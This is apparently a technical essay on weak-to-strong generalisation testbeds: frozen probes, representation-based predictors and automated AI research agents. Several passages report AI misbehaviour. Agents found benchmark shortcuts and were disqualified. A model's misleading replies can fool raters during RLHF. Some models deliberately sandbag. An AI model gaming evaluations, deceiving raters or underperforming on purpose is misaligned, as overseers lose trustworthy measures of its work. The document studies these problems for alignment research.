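The last layer computes a weighted sum of the final activations, so the gradient with respect to its weights is just those activations. An ordinary probe on the last layer therefore uses a small subset of the gradient features and is nested within the model that uses all of them. Theorems about fixed features still apply to fine-tuning in this regime, but the representation is far longer. A student with 7 billion weights has 7 billion gradient features and may have only a few thousand weak labels, so it could fit all of those labels without matching its supervisor on other inputs.

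Xue and colleagues cite research indicating that language model fine-tuning largely stays in this regime. Moniri and Hassani cite the same research to justify their regression results, but add that practical fine-tuning can go beyond this regime and change the features. The improvement from 72% to 78% shows that such changes can matter for weak-to-strong generalisation.

### Predicting results from representations

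Xue and colleagues tested whether they could use representations recorded before any weak training to predict which supervisors would produce good students. Their measure is based on P_s(I − P_w), the matrix described earlier that picks out the part of the labels the student can learn but the supervisor can't.

For large samples and squared error, they prove that this part determines how far the student falls short of its ceiling:

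average (student − ceiling)² ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

where y is the list of n correct labels. An experimenter without correct labels can't calculate the right-hand side, so Xue and colleagues replace it with the worst case. They compute the operator norm of P_s(I − P_w), which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. The squared norm times the average squared label gives an upper limit on the student's shortfall.

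Suppose the correct answer y has variance 1 and the student has a feature equal to y. The supervisor's only useful feature is √0.6·y + √0.4·z, where z is independent noise with variance 1. With plenty of correct labels, the supervisor learns 0.6y + 0.49z and has an error of 0.40. The student can't express z, so it learns 0.6y and has an error of 0.16. The squared norm is 0.40, so the upper limit is no better than the supervisor's own error. A second version of the measure, ‖P_s(I − P_w)P_s‖, gives exactly 0.16 when squared. In the experiments, however, the two versions performed about equally well.

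Because the norm measures the worst case, it can't rank supervisors with truncated features when there is almost no penalty. A student with even one more independent feature than its supervisor can then learn some pattern that the supervisor can't learn at all, so the norm is 1 whether the supervisor has 10 features or 300. With a larger penalty, features that vary little count for less, and the norm can distinguish between supervisors.

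Xue and colleagues tried the measure in three settings. In each, they kept the student the same and changed the supervisor.

| Tasks | Student | Supervisors | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three molecular properties | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Last layer only |
| Two kinds of moral judgement | NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into vectors | 22 similar models | Last layer only |
| Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole network |

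The measure ranked students well in all three settings, including the one with full fine-tuning. Model size was a less reliable predictor. In the molecular setting, some small supervisors that had trained for longer produced better students than larger supervisors did. On the reading-comprehension task, size barely predicted the student's error among the smaller language models, but the measure still tracked it.

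For the fine-tuned models, Xue and colleagues used activations recorded from every layer before fine-tuning, because the final layer's activations alone gave worse results. These activations predicted the outcome, which suggests that a network's starting representation still strongly influences the result when all its weights can change. This is the best evidence so far that findings about frozen features can be useful for fine-tuned models.

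But the measure may succeed largely because it reflects how good the supervisor is. The norm is lower when the supervisor can express more of the possible label patterns, and such a supervisor will usually be more accurate and have more accurate students. Xue and colleagues compared the norm with the student's error, not with the student's gain over the supervisor, so a high correlation doesn't show that the measure predicts weak-to-strong generalisation. The measure also ranks students without estimating their accuracy.

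Calculating the norm requires choosing a variance cut-off and an effective penalty for the student, and a second pair shared by all the supervisors. Choosing these four numbers by comparing the results with true errors would use correct labels. To make a strict prediction, an experimenter should fix them on one task and apply them unchanged to another.

### A student that learns new features

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a student that has to learn its own features. Each input consists of three vectors in random order: two signals related to the label (+1 or −1) and one noise vector. An easy signal points in one direction for +1 and another for −1. A hard signal also has a separate direction for each label, but it may appear with either sign, so it cancels out when many examples are added together.

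Some inputs contain only easy signals, some only hard ones and some one of each. The supervisor is linear and learns the easy signals, so it labels the mixed inputs correctly but does no better than chance on inputs with only hard signals. If those inputs make up 30% of the data, its accuracy is about 85%.

The student is a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Different units can respond to the plus and minus versions of a hard signal. Training changes the first layer from a small random start and keeps the second fixed, whereas training a probe changes only the last layer.

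The mixed inputs make weak-to-strong generalisation possible. They contain both signals, and the easy signal makes nearly all their labels correct. The student can therefore learn from them what the hard signal means and apply this to inputs where the supervisor was guessing.

The student can also copy the supervisor exactly, so the pair is nested, as in the truncated-feature experiment. Two ReLU units with opposite weights can reproduce a linear unit because max(0, a) − max(0, −a) = a for any number a.

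Oh and colleagues prove that there are two regimes. When data are scarce, the student fits the weak labels largely by memorising the noise in each example. Even so, it can learn the hard signals well enough to make almost no errors on new inputs, if the quantity

n p² h⁴ / (σ⁴ d)

is above a certain constant. Here n is the number of weak labels, p the share of mixed inputs, h the length of a hard signal, σ the noise level and d the number of dimensions. Below a similar constant, the student keeps making errors on a sizeable share of the inputs with only hard signals.

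When data are abundant, the student learns both kinds of signal before it memorises much noise. If training stops at a suitable time, the student gives the correct answer even for training examples with wrong labels. Those examples then have the largest remaining loss, and if training continues, fitting them can undo what the student has learned. In simulations, Oh and colleagues observed this decline, but they did not prove it.

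In the simulations, a supervisor with 85.1% accuracy labelled three training sets of different sizes. The middle column gives the quantity above.

| Weak labels | n p² h⁴ / (σ⁴ d) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | Student fits every label but stays close to its supervisor's accuracy |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | Student fits the labels and outperforms its supervisor |
| 20,000 | 135 | Student becomes almost perfect early on, then gets worse |

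Oh and colleagues looked for the same pattern in pairs of handwritten digits, some of which they had made almost invisible to act as hard signals. The student's average gain was −1.4 points with 500 weak labels, 2.4 with 1,000, 2.0 with 1,500 and 0.7 with 2,500. This fits the theory, but there were just five runs of each size, and only the gain at 1,000 labels clearly exceeds the variation between runs.

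The rise and later fall resemble what Medvedev and colleagues found for random features, where a student also has to stop training before it copies its supervisor. The new mechanism may not depend on learned features either. A probe on a frozen network might learn from the mixed inputs in the same way if the network already had units for both versions of the hard signal. This could be tested by freezing a first layer trained on correct labels and training only the last layer on weak labels.

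### A student that already knows the hard part

That analysis starts the student from random weights, so it can't show how pretraining helps. The third mechanism studied by Moniri and Hassani involves a pretrained student. The correct answer combines an easy component, specific to the task, with a hard component that many tasks share. Both depend on the input only through a few weighted sums, which a network has to discover. The supervisor can learn only the easy component. The student learned the hard component in pretraining but has never seen the easy one.

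Training is a single gradient descent step on the first layer of a two-layer network. Moniri and Hassani show that the student can learn the easy component from the supervisor's labels while retaining the hard one, so it combines knowledge that neither model had in full. A probe on the student's original features might fail to do this, because those features could lack the easy component, which full fine-tuning can add.

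It is less certain that the student retains the hard component over longer training. The supervisor's labels contain no information about that component, so matching them would not require the student to keep using it. A single gradient step avoids this problem, but fine-tuning in practice takes thousands of steps. An experimenter could measure any loss of the hard component directly by saving the network at intervals, freezing each copy, and training one probe to predict the easy component and another to predict the hard one.

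## Do the results hold for large models and human supervisors?

Most weak-to-strong experiments use models small enough to train many times. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues took a method developed on small models and tried it on a large production model. They fine-tuned their students, so the study tests small testbeds in general and frozen ones only indirectly, though several of the methods it produced start by reading the student while it is still frozen.

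### A search on small models

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer model with eight times as many parameters. The main task was to choose the better of two chatbot replies. This is close to reward modelling, on which students had recovered little of the gap in 2023. Two other tasks were to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct and whether a piece of code was correct.

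Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on the chat task, including ordinary training on the weak labels and training on only the confident ones. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then worked on the same task for a combined 800 hours over five days. They proposed methods, ran the training and shared their findings. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97, and their work cost about $18,000 in total.

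That figure is probably too high. The agents had no correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR calculated from the correct test labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set. Lucky runs alone can't explain the rise from 0.23, but tests on new data are a better guide to what the methods can do.

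### Correcting labels with the student's own opinion

One of the agents' methods, EM Posterior, scored 0.78. It uses the untrained student to estimate which weak labels are wrong. The student chooses between replies A and B under several wordings of the question, with the replies in both orders. Each time, its margin is the difference between the log probabilities it gives to the two answers. The method combines these margins into a prior probability that A is better.

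The method then fits a noise model with two rates: how often the supervisor picks A when A is better, and how often it picks A when B is better. These rates vary between examples, depending on such things as the supervisor's confidence and how much the student's margin changes with the wording. If the supervisor has picked A, Bayes' rule gives

odds that A is better = prior odds × (rate when A is better / rate when B is better)

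Suppose the student gives A a prior probability of 30%. If the two rates are 0.9 and 0.1, the corrected probability is 79%, so the supervisor's label stays A. If the rates are 0.55 and 0.45, the corrected probability is 34%, and the label changes to B. With a prior of 50%, the corrected probability is 90% or 55%, so the label stays A in both cases. As long as the supervisor does better than chance, the method can change a label only if the student's prior favours the other answer.

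The method then fine-tunes the student on the corrected probabilities, uses its new predictions to re-estimate the noise model, and repeats this once. It uses no ground-truth labels at any stage. As Li and Cai showed for regression, comparing predictions with each other can't reveal an error they all share. If the student and supervisor both favour longer replies, for example, EM Posterior will treat their shared mistakes as correct.

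The highest-scoring method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail, with a PGR of 0.93, relies even more on the student. It trains a probe on the student's activations, without labels, to find a direction that gives consistent answers when the two replies swap places. The weak labels determine which end of that direction means "A is better". Training then gives little weight to examples on which the probe and supervisor disagree. A high PGR from such a method may be better evidence that it can draw out a pretrained model's existing knowledge than that it can learn from flawed labels.

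### Keeping the labels that the student can predict

Overlap Density, another of the agents' methods, scored 0.75 by fine-tuning the student on only half the training examples. It chooses them using a frozen embedding of each example, which is a vector taken from one of the student's layers. An example ranks higher if a logistic regression trained on the rest of the data predicts its weak label, if its nearest neighbours share that label, if it lies in a crowded region of the embedding space, and if the supervisor is moderately confident about it. The method keeps the half with the highest combined score.

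This may seem the wrong half to keep, because students in the experiments with truncated probes copied the errors that their features could predict and ignored random flips. To see what this kind of filter can do, suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On 800 short questions, it is right 80% of the time and its errors are random. On the other 200, which are long, it always answers "yes", which is right half the time.

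A logistic regression with one feature for the correct answer and one for length gives the weak label of a short question a probability of 80% if the label is correct and 20% if it is wrong. It gives the weak label of any long question a probability of almost 100%. Keeping the 500 most predictable labels therefore retains all the long questions and 300 correctly labelled short ones.

| | All 1,000 labels | Most predictable 500 |
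|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 160 | 0 |
| Errors on long questions | 100 | 100 |
| Share of labels that are wrong | 26% | 20% |

The filter removes all the random errors, but the share of labels with a patterned error doubles from 10% to 20%. With enough data, a flexible student trained on either the filtered or the unfiltered labels will answer short questions correctly and answer "yes" to every long one. Its accuracy will be 90%, compared with 74% for the supervisor. If the ceiling is 100%, its PGR is 0.62, even though it has corrected none of the errors on long questions. The filter mainly reduces the amount of training data the student needs, by removing errors that would otherwise average out.

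The preference for moderate confidence may reduce this problem. The agent's code treats very confident weak labels as a possible sign of a shortcut, and a supervisor that always answers "yes" to long questions may be very confident about them. It is also possible that most of Qwen1.5's mistakes on the chat task had no pattern that the embeddings could capture. Comparing the share of correct labels in the kept and discarded halves for each kind of question would help to settle this. EleutherAI's simpler probe-based filter did poorly.

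*Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a neural network to estimate from the supervisor's hidden states whether each weak label is correct, then trains the student on the labels rated most likely to be correct. In the example above, such a network could learn that the supervisor is unreliable on long questions, but only if its training data included some long questions with known answers.

### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

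To test whether the methods worked beyond the chat task, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to the maths and code tasks, changing only their settings. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives the results. The method that had scored 0.97 on chat reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human researchers' best result. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It depended heavily on the student's untrained answers, which were much less accurate on code than on maths.

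The researchers then tried EM Posterior with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training infrastructure, on a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They don't report a PGR for this test, so it isn't clear how much room there was for improvement. It's also unclear whether EM Posterior was the method that had failed on code. Anthropic's summary calls the method tried on Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective, but EM Posterior had scored 0.78 and the highest score was 0.97, so the highest-scoring method may never have been tried at this scale.

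Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the untrained model's margins, which were too small on the production data to change many labels. This fits the calculation above, in which a student that initially favours neither label never overturns its supervisor's labels. They suspect that the margins understated Sonnet 4's knowledge, because they had only asked it to choose A or B in a single token. Letting it reason before answering might have produced larger margins.

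A news report, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, is harsher, saying the results vanished in production. One trial of one method is too little evidence to conclude that nothing found on small models will transfer, but Wen and colleagues' explanation is also untested. A linear probe trained on the model's frozen activations with correct labels could test it. If the probe predicted the preferences well, the model had the information and the single-token question failed to elicit it. If the probe did badly at every layer, the model may not have represented the answer in a usable form.

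Small testbeds can also lead researchers to reject methods that would work on large models. Wen and colleagues found that methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, and they suspect more capable models would have done better. Probes on a frozen network can't be used to test these methods, because a probe neither takes a prompt nor generates answers.

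A follow-up had more success with scaling. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, such as deception, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The agents optimised for several benchmarks at once for each fault, and when they optimised for only one, the result didn't generalise.

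This supports developing methods on several datasets, but it doesn't show that learning from weak labels scales, because the agents were guided by benchmark scores, not a weak supervisor. The same applies to the study's largest experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Automated audits of the trained model's behaviour determined which dataset was best. That dataset closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, close to the released model's 72%.

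### Shortcuts in the testbed

The agents in the original study also found ways to score well without solving the intended problem. On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the supervisor. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove such patterns from the data, but none of them predicted the shortcuts that the agents found. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

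Testing on harder or differently sourced data did not expose the shortcuts. On maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the out-of-distribution test sets, presumably because those sets contained the same patterns. A testbed should therefore include at least one held-out dataset that is built differently and used only once, after the method is final. A simple control is to repeat the experiment with shuffled weak labels. If the student does almost as well, the method is getting its answers from somewhere other than the supervisor.

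Probes make it especially easy to overuse a test set because they train quickly. On a test of 2,000 questions, a probe with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.9 points. If 1,000 equally good probes made independent errors, the highest-scoring one would score about 3 points above its true accuracy by luck. With 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, this would raise its PGR by about 0.15. Probes trained on the same features make similar errors, so the real effect would be smaller.

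People who supervise a model on problems they can't solve have no score like the one that guided the agents. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated research can be dangerous on such tasks because human judgement of them is flawed, so errors may go unnoticed.

### Students that can predict people

The gains measured today could shrink as students get better at predicting their supervisors' mistakes. Future models may predict people much better than today's students predict small models, since they learn from enormous amounts of human-written text.

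A frozen testbed can vary this directly by giving the student a feature that partly reveals the supervisor's errors. Suppose the weak labels are g = t + e, where t is the truth and e is an error with average square E. The student's original features can express t but are uncorrelated with e. The experimenter adds a feature z, equal to e plus independent noise of variance τ². With squared error, unlimited weak labels and no penalty, the student learns

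t + ρz, where ρ = E/(E + τ²)

Here ρ is the share of the supervisor's error that the student can predict. The student's error is ρE, so its PGR, calculated from squared errors, is 1 − ρ. If the noise variance is three times E, the student can predict a quarter of the error and has a PGR of 0.75. If the noise variance is a ninth of E, the student can predict 90% of the error and has a PGR of 0.1. Writing the supervisor's answer into a language model's prompt brought PGR almost to zero, which is close to the extreme case where ρ is 1.

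The experimenter can also vary how readily the student uses z. With a penalty on large weights, multiplying z by 10 makes it easier to use, because the student then needs only a tenth of the weight for the same effect. This may roughly correspond to a language model that readily learns to predict human judgements.

None of this shows which value of ρ describes a future model with human supervisors. To estimate ρ for a current model, researchers could fine-tune it as the student on raters' labels for questions that experts have also answered, then measure how often it repeats the raters' mistakes on new questions. The ceiling model's answers would show how many of those mistakes the student would have made anyway. A probe on a frozen network might underestimate how often a fine-tuned student repeats human errors, because the probe can't form new features for them.

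### What the student already knows

A language model that corrects its supervisor on a science question could be recalling answers or explanations from its pretraining text. No such text would exist for a problem beyond human ability. Today's experiments may therefore make weak supervision look easier than it will be.

With a frozen testbed, an experimenter can choose representations with less of this help, such as those from DINO networks or random-feature models. A more precise test would pretrain two networks on the same text, except with documents about the task removed for one of them, and compare students built on each. Each student would need its own ceiling because removing the documents could also make the features worse for the task.

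Experimenters can't remove what a trained network has already learned, and they seldom know everything a large model was trained on. Choosing a different frozen network also doesn't let them test tasks that people can't do, because computing performance gap recovered (PGR) still requires correct answers.

### The mistakes people make

Unlike truncated probes, human raters can contradict themselves. They can also share a misconception, or give too much credit to a reply that sounds confident.

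In a testbed, experimenters can vary the balance between random and repeated errors, concentrate errors in groups that the student can recognise, and give several supervisors the same mistakes. They can also use real human labels. For questions with expert answers, they could train the same probe separately on raters' labels, on labels from an equally accurate truncated supervisor, and on correct labels with random flips. If the probe repeated the raters' mistakes about as often as the truncated supervisor's, that would support using truncated supervisors as stand-ins for people on this task, but it would not show how people err on problems that nobody can check.

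Human errors may also depend on the student's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model being trained writes the replies that people or a reward model score. Suppose a rater mistakes 5% of bad replies for good ones. If the model produces 20 bad replies and the rater's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one fools the rater is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Training on the rater's approval then reinforces the misleading replies. A probe doesn't write replies, so its supervisor's errors stay fixed. An experimenter can imitate part of the effect by selecting the stored examples that the supervisor scores highest, but can't show which new examples a model would find by searching.

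One advantage of human supervision over the standard experiment is that developers can often pay experts to check a small share of the labels. Li and Cai prove that for a linear student, combining weak supervisors with a few correct labels can work better than any method that uses the correct labels alone. This holds when correct labels are few relative to the task's complexity and the best combination of supervisors captures most of the truth. Their proof doesn't extend to ordinary fine-tuning, but researchers could use a testbed with real human labels to check whether the same advantage appears there.

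A student might also underperform on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, fine-tuning on a single demonstration restored the abilities of models that had been deliberately underperforming. A linear probe can't underperform deliberately, because training only minimises its loss. But an experimenter could freeze an underperforming language model and train two probes on its activations, one with correct labels and one with weak labels. The first would show whether the model still represents the right answer, and the second would show whether weak labels are enough to find it.
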